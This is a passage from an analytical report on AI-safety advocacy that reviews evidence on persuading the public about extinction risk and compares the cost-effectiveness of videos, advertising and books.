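The study had no comparison group, so the first row can't show how much of the rise the argument caused. People who attend an evening event for a book with that title are also not typical. They arrived with a median estimate of about 50 per cent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Forty people completed the first survey but not the second, and if unimpressed people were more likely to leave early, the results from the remaining 89 overstate the change. The polling was anonymous, but some people may still have felt pressure to give the answer the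 speaker wanted. The speaker, Soares, was also an author of the study. The second survey took place the same evening, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

The ten experts are too few to prove anything, and only two of them changed their views. Kestin and Soares suggest that the counterarguments may have meant more to people who understand how AI models work. One counterargument was that models trained on human writing might interpret human values more easily.

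A longer debate among well-informed people produced even less movement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Josh Rosenberg, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project from April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, to argue for many hours. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

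The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence about voters who have never considered the question. It does suggest that organisations shouldn't expect longer explanations to win over informed opponents. But some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Much of the disagreement with them is over timing, which an advocate doesn't address by arguing that AI could be dangerous in principle.

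Noah Wilson tested much shorter arguments on people who had presumably thought far less about the subject. In a pilot study, he gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, one of four texts about catastrophic risk that took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and asking them how a text affected them encourages them to say that it did. The study also had no control group, since everyone read one of the texts, so the 79 per cent can't be converted into a treatment effect.

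Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so he could compare their effects. A story about a gradual loss of control did best and an explanation of how AI systems take goals literally did worst, but the differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.18). He also reported an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228, which measures only how much the texts' effects differed from one another. He took it as confirmation that the texts had moved people moderately, but all four could have moved people a great deal, or not at all, and produced the same figure.

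### Starting from nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for the other approach. The authors, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, also want to prevent catastrophe, but they think the extinction message has had enough time to work. By November 2025 the public had been hearing it from famous scientists for well over two years. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when CAIS published its statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose with the news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot.

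Their explanation is psychological. According to terror management theory, people who think about death cling harder to what they already believe, so they may notice a message as stark as the title of Soares's book and then dismiss it. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic to them. And they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. An AI takeover, which nobody has experienced, is harder for a parent to imagine than losing a child.

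These ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. A classic experiment on terror management theory also failed to replicate when 21 laboratories repeated it for *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022).

Nuclear war is a possible counterexample to the claim about personal experience. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, among the films that changed public opinion. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The reply is fair, but it implies that extinction would become easier to talk about once AI systems had done some visible damage, and the attack on Hugging Face came eight months after the paper.

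In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which subjects work best. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. They picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the message least likely to do so. A message scores zero if respondents pick it equally often as most likely and least likely. Each respondent saw each message 3.3 times on average, so a fairly small sample can produce a stable ranking.

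Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The three messages about children got similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that it came last in every group, and accounts of the study often repeat this.

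Forcing people to choose between messages stops them from calling every message persuasive, but it only shows how the messages compare with each other. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages would get people to sign a petition or none would. Respondents also only predicted their own behaviour, and were not given a petition to sign. The test is therefore good evidence that Americans find messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction, but weak evidence about what would get them to act.

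There are also doubts about jobs, the winning theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation, but the increase was among people who knew more about technology.

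A successful campaign on nearer harms would still have to produce laws that help prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over suicides linked to chatbots will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, and that governments can later apply these to more dangerous systems. They cite environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy, as an illustration rather than a prediction. They admit that a campaign could achieve only parental controls, or provoke the industry into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic. The first concern is close to Leicht's objection that any law such a movement won would leave out extinction.

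Much of the dispute is about which policies to ask for. Worries about children can build support for audits and incident reports, since the same audit can look for both harm to children and catastrophic risks. But few people would give up the benefits of AI to prevent harms that a narrower law could deal with, so these worries probably can't build support for a worldwide halt.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

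Another objection to the extinction message is that it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, for example through biased decisions or deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, all about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

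The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistically significant after correction. In the third and largest experiment, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

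Readers can therefore worry about both extinction and current harms, and an organisation that talks about extinction need not fear making them indifferent to deepfakes. The same may not be true of institutions, since a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the evidence on policy and public debate and concludes that attention to current harms has not decreased, and in some cases has grown, alongside the discussion of extinction.

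Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the best available evidence on how extinction stories affect people's beliefs, because they have control groups and large samples. They don't settle which message an advocate should choose, since the article does not compare how much the two kinds of headline increased support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi did record whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on distraction.

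### What persuasion achieves on other subjects

Political scientists have run far more experiments on elections and social issues than anyone has on AI. Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) uses many survey experiments to show that people of different parties who receive the same information usually move in the same direction and by similar, small amounts. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck had earlier tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The extinction headlines had about five times that effect. The questions were different, but a larger effect for the headlines makes sense because most Americans had firm opinions about Clinton and Trump, and far fewer have firm opinions about superintelligence.

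*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 of their own advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements worked noticeably better than others, but common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were little help in predicting which. Both sides of the argument over extinction should therefore be wary of relying on such theories, whether MIRI's theory that audiences respect candour or Trippenbach and colleagues' theory about the fear of death.

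Effects outside surveys are usually smaller. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Its best estimate of their effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes changed minds, but the change had faded by election day. The paper found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't follow their party. AI risk is still more like a ballot measure than a presidential election, so advocates can hope for some effect, though this will become less true if the parties take opposite sides.

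Kalla and Broockman later ran a field experiment that is closer to what an AI safety organisation might do. They randomly assigned 31,404 voters to receive interest groups' television advertisements for three weeks, about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. Voters remembered the advertisements, but three of the four hardly affected their opinions, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day.

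Other formats have had longer-lasting effects. When Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had people read newspaper opinion pieces, about half of the initial effect remained after ten days and was still there after a month. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation about prejudice against transgender people still had an effect three months later. People may keep opinions they have had to think about, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

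Survey experiments overstate how much effect a message will have outside the survey. Researchers pay people to read the message, so most of them do, and question them a minute or two later, before they have forgotten it or heard a rebuttal. Outside a survey, most people scroll past the message. Those who stop often already agree with it, and opponents such as Leading the Future can pay to rebut it.

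### From a survey result to 1,000 people

Suppose an organisation shows the extinction headlines to 1,000 people and wants to know how many will think differently a month later. The starting figure below comes from Hoes and Gilardi, and the share who pay attention is a guess.

- An average rise of 0.25 points on a five-point scale is equivalent to 250 people each moving up by one point.
- A five-point scale has four steps, and only one of them takes a person from the neutral midpoint to the concerned side. If the moves fall evenly across the scale, about 60 people cross over.
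- If three in ten of the people reached read the headlines properly, that number falls to 18.
- If half of the effect survives, as it did with the opinion pieces, 9 people remain.

The estimate is therefore about nine lasting changes of mind per 1,000 people reached. It would be 30 if everyone read the headlines as carefully as paid participants do, and zero if the effect faded as it did with the television advertisements. A video that an organisation says has reached a million people could therefore have changed 30,000 minds lastingly, or none.

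The nine people have also changed only their view of what AI can do, and they may have no opinion on what the government should do about it. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, Bullock and colleagues did find that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some systems. But that is a correlation, and people who dislike AI for other reasons might both report more risk and support restrictions.

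### Agreement without urgency

By late 2026, most Americans agreed with much of what safety organisations tell them. The pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, and that 80 per cent expected it to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. But when he ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI came 22nd, about level with crime. The newsletter thezvi reported both findings in October 2026.

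Earlier polls had the same pattern. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. In April 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 63 per cent thought AI hurt people's privacy and 56 per cent thought it hurt job creation. But 43 per cent said AI made no difference to their own lives, which may partly explain why it ranks so low.

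How important AI appears in polls depends a good deal on the question. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), people could call any number of issues "very important" to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16, with 44 per cent calling it very important, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. In an AP-NORC poll reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten said new laws on AI should be a high priority for Congress, and eight in ten said the same of the cost of living.

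Fewer people choose AI when they have to pick a single issue. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked people for their top issue just before the November elections. The cost of living got 48 per cent, democratic norms 26 and immigration 13, which leaves 13 per cent for AI and every other subject combined. Lawmakers who hear that four in ten voters consider AI very important may reasonably reply that hardly any of them will base their vote on it.

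Data centres are a partial exception. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42 per cent said that limiting their construction was very important or the most important issue. Pew Research Center found that 61 per cent of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8 per cent liked them for it. This supports the view that people respond to what they can see near their homes. But they may not support limits on how capable AI may become, since many of them would be satisfied if the data centre were built in another state.

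Pew Research Center also found that AI was very important to 54 per cent of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34 per cent of those who preferred Republicans. The gap was much larger for the environment, at 66 per cent to 15, so AI is still the less partisan issue.

Salience can change quickly, though. Shor reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. The rise followed the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone. This weakens the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues, based on the years up to 2025, that the public won't respond to talk of extinction. But Coxon was an insider who gave up his job, and he spoke within months of the attack. The same words in an organisation's advertisement, in a quieter month, might have little effect. It is also too early to tell how much of the rise will last.

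If most voters already accept that the risk is real, a campaign to make them care more about it can achieve more than another campaign to persuade them of it. None of the experiments on AI messages described here measured whether people ranked AI above other issues a month later, which is probably the most important thing for an organisation that works through voters to find out.

### Which audiences the studies cover

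Nearly all participants in message tests have been Americans who answer online surveys. Hoes and Gilardi also included 1,500 British participants, and the audience for the Harvard lecture was recruited largely through a university and a bookshop. None of the studies above tested messages on lawmakers, their staff, journalists or company executives.

Opinion surveys cover more countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary policies. People were 12 percentage points likelier to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first, though in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Overall, people preferred international to national regulation by about 3 points, but Chinese respondents preferred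 national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. This matters to MIRI, whose proposal depends on an agreement that includes both countries. The experiment compared policies rather than messages, so it doesn't show which messages would work in each country.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for people who would be easiest to mobilise, using a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and recommended two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people, use AI a great deal, worry about their own office jobs and protest more often than most. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and better off, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about society than about themselves. The published message test breaks its results down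 by characteristics such as age, sex and vote rather than by these groups, so it doesn't show whether either group would respond to the messages about jobs and children.

The test did find some differences by age and politics. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which might interest an organisation worried about losing Republicans. With 1,063 people divided into so many groups, though, some of these differences are probably noise.

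An organisation can fill some of the gaps itself by testing messages. Wilson recruited 80 people for $125.71, or about $1.57 each. At that price, an organisation could compare people who read a message with people who read nothing for about $3,500. This would pay for roughly 1,100 people in each group, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point difference in the share who agree. Choosing between two messages that both work costs much more. If their effects differ by only two points, each group needs about 10,000 people, and the test would cost more than $31,000. Contacting the same people again a month later costs extra, but without that follow-up the organisation learns only what they thought a few minutes after reading.

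## Buying attention through video, advertising and books

Even when a message tests well, getting people to see it costs money. An organisation can make films, buy advertisements or write a book. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which Abramovitch believed was the first public estimate of what such spending achieves. They subtitled it *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, after the evaluator that compares global health charities by how much good they do per dollar. Both had an interest in the answer, since Chen works for Manifund, a funding platform on which AI safety videos are among the most popular projects, and Abramovitch distributes some of its money.

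### The formula and its weights

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, a minute of video watched, weighted for who is watching and what they hear. The score for a channel is:

views × length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight ÷ cost

Abramovitch, who did the calculations, collected view counts and video lengths from YouTube with a short program. He used creators' own viewing figures when they sent them, and otherwise assumed that the average viewer watches a third of a video. He set the three weights by judgement.

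The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It rises with influence, money or talent, usually to between 1 and 10, though Abramovitch would go as high as a billion for an audience of only the US president. He used income as a rough guide, since the average American earns about seven times the world average. He gave his highest weight, 12, to the audience of Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years.

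Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important, compared with an average Miles video. If a donor would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's, the other video scores 0.25. The message weight runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as useful, would give a careers video 1 and a pause video 0.5. MIRI would presumably reverse those weights, so it could accept every other figure in the estimate and still fund different channels.

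Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The best results came from AI Species, an animated explainer channel, and The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, both of which earn money from their audience. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes also did well, while long podcasts and short clips did badly.

For comparison, they estimated that a dollar spent promoting a video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people, so a dollar also buys about 8 viewer-minutes, or 24 with a weight of 3 for an American audience. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10. These comparisons leave out the cost of making the advertisement. They also leave out the fidelity weight, which was 0.5 or less for nearly every channel, so the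 gap between videos and advertisements depends partly on how much one thinks an advertisement can explain in 30 seconds.

### One film worked by hand

Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film about superintelligence, wasn't in the original estimate. A reader supplied the figures for it:

- 507,000 views of a 27-minute film would be 13,689,000 minutes if everyone watched to the end.
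- If the average viewer watched a third, the total is 4,563,000 minutes.
- Divided by $20,000, that is about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any weighting.

The $20,000 is the prize the film won in a Future of Life Institute contest, and the reader didn't know whether it covered Shepherd's costs. The figure would double to 456 if she spent only $10,000, and fall to 76 if the true cost, including her and her crew's time, was $60,000.

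Multiplying the film's 228 minutes by weights of 4 for the audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for the message gives 456 quality-adjusted minutes, well above the range for good channels. A donor who wants to recruit researchers, and so gives the message a weight of only 0.25, gets 114, which is below that range.

### How the ranking changes

In the comments on the estimate, Michael Dickens ranked the same ten channels by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar. The last column below is based on his second list, which averaged the two measures. Both columns use the data before any corrections or weights.

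| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 10 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3= | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 3= | 4 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7= | 7 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 7= | 6 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 8 |
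| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The TikTok channel ranks first by views but last by minutes watched because its clips are so short. The weights change the rankings of other channels. Miles gets about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar, which puts him seventh, but his combined weight of 12 raises that to about 380, above the range for good channels. Abramovitch set the weight after asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local social evening, so his sample came mostly from the few viewers who ended up near the field. Trazzi, who makes The Inside View as well as the TikTok clips, also pointed out that Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber and one of the few to show his face, which would make him easy to remember whatever his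 audience was like.

Trazzi also disputed the scores for his own videos. Abramovitch had given his YouTube interviews a combined weight of 0.2 and his clips 0.1. Trazzi put the interviews at 2.7, arguing that The Cognitive Revolution, which had about twelve times his weight, had republished one of them. He first proposed 2 for the clips, then lowered it to 1 when another reader doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in. He also said the estimate had missed 90% of the minutes people spent watching the clips. With his figure of 4.15 million minutes and the $26,000 cost that Abramovitch defends, the clips score 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, around the middle of the table. That score is unchanged by Trazzi's weight of 1 but falls to 16 with Abramovitch's.

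The largest possible change to the table would come from adding the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, whose fans include heads of state. Chen wanted to include him, but Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes are about AI safety and nobody in the informal survey had mentioned him. On a scale that gives the president a weight of a billion, one minute of the president's viewing would outweigh everything in the table. Counting influence that large makes the rest of the calculation nearly irrelevant, and it is also the best argument for spending the money on meetings with officials.

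### What counts as a cost

Abramovitch counted every creator's unpaid time as a cost, at a market rate, because otherwise people could improve their scores by not paying themselves. Trazzi thought his clips had cost $8,000, based on four weeks of grant-funded work. Abramovitch counted all thirteen weeks since the first clip at the same $2,000 a week, which comes to $26,000. His rule is sensible for a donor, who will eventually have to pay for the work, but it requires guessing what each person could have earned elsewhere.

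Miles's costs were guessed to be $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that people had watched his channel for 46 million minutes, not 32 million. He estimated a further 97 million minutes for his appearances on Computerphile, a larger computer science channel. Counting all of those minutes, but only the grants as costs, raises his score from about 380 to about 5,700. The higher score is too generous because it leaves out Computerphile's own costs, but his two scores differ by far more than most channels' scores differ from each other.

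Abramovitch also subtracts a channel's revenue from its costs. The Cognitive Revolution cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, so he counts only $250,000 and its score triples. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, and he admits that the formula "somewhat breaks" here. A donor wants to know what the next dollar will add, which may be very little for a podcast that already covers its costs. Abramovitch acknowledges that his estimate gives averages over past spending. He did not credit creators with future growth because they would all have predicted a lot of it.

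Some of the data were also wrong. According to Trazzi, the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and about 12 million of them came from three films on killer drones and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about 1 million, which would move it from joint third to ninth by views per dollar. Abramovitch agreed that this was the entry he had estimated most loosely.

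The ten channels all found an audience, and nobody has added up the money spent on channels that didn't, which matters to anyone funding new ones. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promotes a three-month programme for twenty people on the grounds that each dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 viewer-minutes. Beginners will probably do worse than that on average, even if one of them becomes very successful.

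### Minutes, actions and learning

Dickens doubted that the hundredth minute a person watches is worth as much as the first. Abramovitch replied that the value falls only slightly, and asked when anyone had acted on a one-minute video. He was fairly sure he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes, but was unsure about 4 million. That makes an hour worth somewhere between 17 and 25 times as much as two minutes, while his formula makes it worth 30 times as much, so by his own judgement his formula overvalues long videos a little. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, defended long videos on the basis of advertising prices, because a view of a short clip earns a creator between a tenth and a hundredth of what a view of a long video does, presumably because viewers of clips rarely buy anything.

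Trazzi's main objection, in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025), was that minutes are the wrong measure. He noted that Abramovitch himself, when pressed, had said the real aims were career changes, protests and letters to governments. Siliconversations, a small channel, had posted a video made solely to persuade viewers to email their representatives. It produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a conversion rate of at least 2.5 per cent. A film by Rational Animations and ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, from what Trazzi heard from people at both, led to many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been a rate of only about 0.14 per cent.

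Trazzi therefore proposed replacing minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who take the action a video promotes. This formula is flawed because a video that promotes no action scores zero, which would include many of the explainers that people in the field credit with their careers. Trazzi partly concedes this, calling the measure a bit short-sighted because a career change can take years and a video may only be the first step. He would rather compare channels within a type, such as podcasts with podcasts, and fund whichever type is scarcest. He also suspects that the same people subscribe to all the channels, in which case adding up the channels' views counts many viewers several times.

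Neither formula measures learning. A maker of interactive training videos, who has a commercial interest in the issue, correctly noted that YouTube reports how long people watch but not whether they understood. He argued that the estimate is therefore really one of cost per view. Another reader compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch replied to such criticisms that viewing time is an imperfect stand-in for engagement and that later estimates should go deeper.

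The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that places articles in newspapers, has tried to measure whether its work changes minds. It surveys people before and after they read an article or watch a video, and its founder reported in the same discussion that 22 per cent, on average, lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. He multiplied such rates by the number of people the group's articles reached, and arrived at 254 minutes of attention per dollar and a total of 1.8 million people who had changed their minds. He warned that his audience figures, mostly newspaper circulations, may be too high. Survey respondents, like participants in the message experiments, read what they are asked to read, but most people who buy a newspaper skip most of its articles.

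### The AI in Context films

80,000 Hours has published unusually full accounts for AI in Context, the video channel it launched in 2025. The first of the channel's two long films retells AI 2027, a scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence. The second is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
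| Cost including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar, from the totals | 525 | 144 |

For the second film, the totals give $0.42 an hour rather than $0.39. Staff time explains a larger discrepancy in the first film's cost, which Abramovitch put at $126,000, using the presenter's figures, and 80,000 Hours later put at about $160,000.

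The charity had expected the first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It got far more, which is good for the channel but means that nobody could have known in advance what the money would buy. Some of the success came from advantages another organisation would have to find for itself. 80,000 Hours announced the film to the 500,000 people on its mailing list, and the subject seems to attract viewers whoever covers it, since the BBC's film on AI 2027 was also unusually popular. However, YouTube users clicked on the film at a higher rate over time, so its appeal went well beyond the charity's existing readers. The second film cost slightly more and got less than a third of the views. It is probably the better guide to how another film would do, though two films are very few to judge by.

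80,000 Hours thinks an hour of video could reasonably be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention, but few of them would have found the charity otherwise. On this estimate, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first film, and between about $1.20 and $117 for the second. 80,000 Hours says that even at a three-hundredth, the cost is towards the lower end of the range for programmes it considers worthwhile. The hundredfold uncertainty about the value of an hour is much larger than the difference between the two films, and than most of the differences between channels in the earlier table.

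In December 2025 the team still didn't know who was watching or whether the films changed what anyone did, and it hadn't decided what it wanted viewers to do afterwards. It called the lack of a final measure its biggest open question.

### ControlAI's advertising plan

Unlike a film-maker, an advertiser can pay for a known number of appearances in front of a chosen audience. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a fundraising document for ControlAI, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour set out how the organisation would campaign for an international ban on artificial superintelligence. About $16 million of the $50 million would buy advertising space. They expect roughly 2 billion impressions (appearances of an advertisement on someone's screen) in the United States. ControlAI currently gets about 200 million, including those it doesn't pay for.

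The figure of 2 billion impressions is based on a YouTube price of about $9 per thousand. Miotti and colleagues give a range of $3 to $23, depending on the advertisement, so $16 million could buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions. They plan to spend only 60 per cent of their advertising budget in the United States. If the $16 million has to cover every country, the American share would buy about 1.1 billion impressions at $9 per thousand.

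Miotti and colleagues' second assumption is that people need to see each key message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. This is a marketing rule of thumb, and they also cite a meta-analysis of research on repetition in advertising. In their illustration they use a cautious total of 800 million impressions, or about three per American adult. Since that is too few, they would concentrate on 10 per cent of adults, who would see about 30 advertisements each, or on 5 per cent, who would see about 60. ControlAI has several key messages. If there are three, and people need to see each one ten times, 30 advertisements per person is just enough, and the campaign reaches about 27 million people. With the full 2 billion impressions, it would reach about 67 million, or about a quarter of American adults.

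Remembering a message also doesn't necessarily mean being persuaded by it, since voters in the television experiment described earlier remembered advertisements that hardly affected their opinions. Miotti and colleagues expect that even after hundreds of exposures, further ones will make people more likely to raise the subject in conversation or vote on it, because the message is newer and more complicated than an advertisement for a drink. They acknowledge that academic research doesn't support this, as most of it concerns selling products.

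The plan's last step is to recruit viewers as email subscribers and ask them to contact lawmakers. ControlAI has 180,000 subscribers and thinks it could have 2 million within a year. About 2 per cent of subscribers act on a typical appeal to contact a lawmaker. At that rate, one appeal to 2 million people would produce about 40,000 messages, or 75 for each member of Congress if spread evenly. ControlAI would concentrate them in a few states, possibly swing states, so that congressional staff would be more likely to notice. The forecast has subscribers growing roughly elevenfold while impressions grow roughly tenfold, so it assumes that new supporters will be about as easy to recruit as the early ones, although the easiest people usually sign up first. ControlAI expects the share of subscribers who act on an appeal to fall, but by less than a factor of ten.

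ControlAI expects each dollar to buy less at larger budgets. It thinks thirty times the advertising money would probably buy 10 to 15 times the impressions, but perhaps only four times. It would also need better staff, because it wants to test and replace advertisements every two weeks rather than every three months. The $50 million budget pays for about six people to do this, and the $500 million budget pays for about twenty at double the salaries.

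At $9 per thousand impressions, advertising would yield only about 28 viewer-minutes per dollar even if everyone watched each advertisement for 15 seconds, compared with 144 and 525 for the two AI in Context films. Advertising makes more sense when an organisation needs specific people to see something repeatedly before a particular date, which a film-maker cannot arrange.

### A book as a purchase of attention

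*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracted a different kind of attention, since a reader who finishes it has spent several hours on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and has usually paid for the book. Reviews, interviews and events such as the one at Harvard brought the argument to people who will never read it, and the title conveys the main point to anyone who sees it in a shop. Sales are a poor measure of the book's reach, since some buyers never start it and many people learn its argument second-hand.

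The cost is just as hard to define. A publisher normally pays for printing and distribution, so a charity's main expenses are the authors' time and any extra publicity it pays for. Under Abramovitch's rules, royalties paid to the charity would reduce the cost, and months of Yudkowsky's time would increase it by what that time would have been worth on other work.

Suppose a book costs $1 million to produce and promote, and each reader spends five hours on it. At the first AI in Context film's rate of 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, the same money would buy 8.75 million hours of viewing. If an hour of reading were worth the same as an hour of video, the book would need 1.75 million readers to match the film. It would need about 580,000 if reading were worth three times as much, and fewer than 6,000 if it were worth 300 times as much. The multipliers of 3 and 300 are the limits that 80,000 Hours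 gave for its website, and a book may hold attention better than a website does. Sales figures alone therefore couldn't show whether the book was a better buy than a film unless they were very high or very low.

ControlAI argues that books can't be scaled up. Miotti and colleagues call the book excellent and say it helped spread awareness, but argue that spending more wouldn't be enough to repeat its success, because "you can't publish a book every week". They describe both the book and the 2023 statement on extinction risk as the work of exceptional individuals following their own taste. ControlAI prefers work that an ordinary recruit can repeat and measure, a preference that supports its request for $50 million.

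The point about repetition is sound, and it applies in part to films, since AI in Context takes 9 to 11 weeks to make each one and finds that a lack of good scripts is the main obstacle to making more. This is a reason not to expect a second $1 million to achieve what the first did, but it doesn't affect whether the first was well spent. A publisher can also extend a successful book cheaply with translations, a paperback or free copies for people who would not have bought one. An advertising campaign is easier to enlarge, but the advertiser has to keep paying for every exposure.

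## Briefing lawmakers one by one

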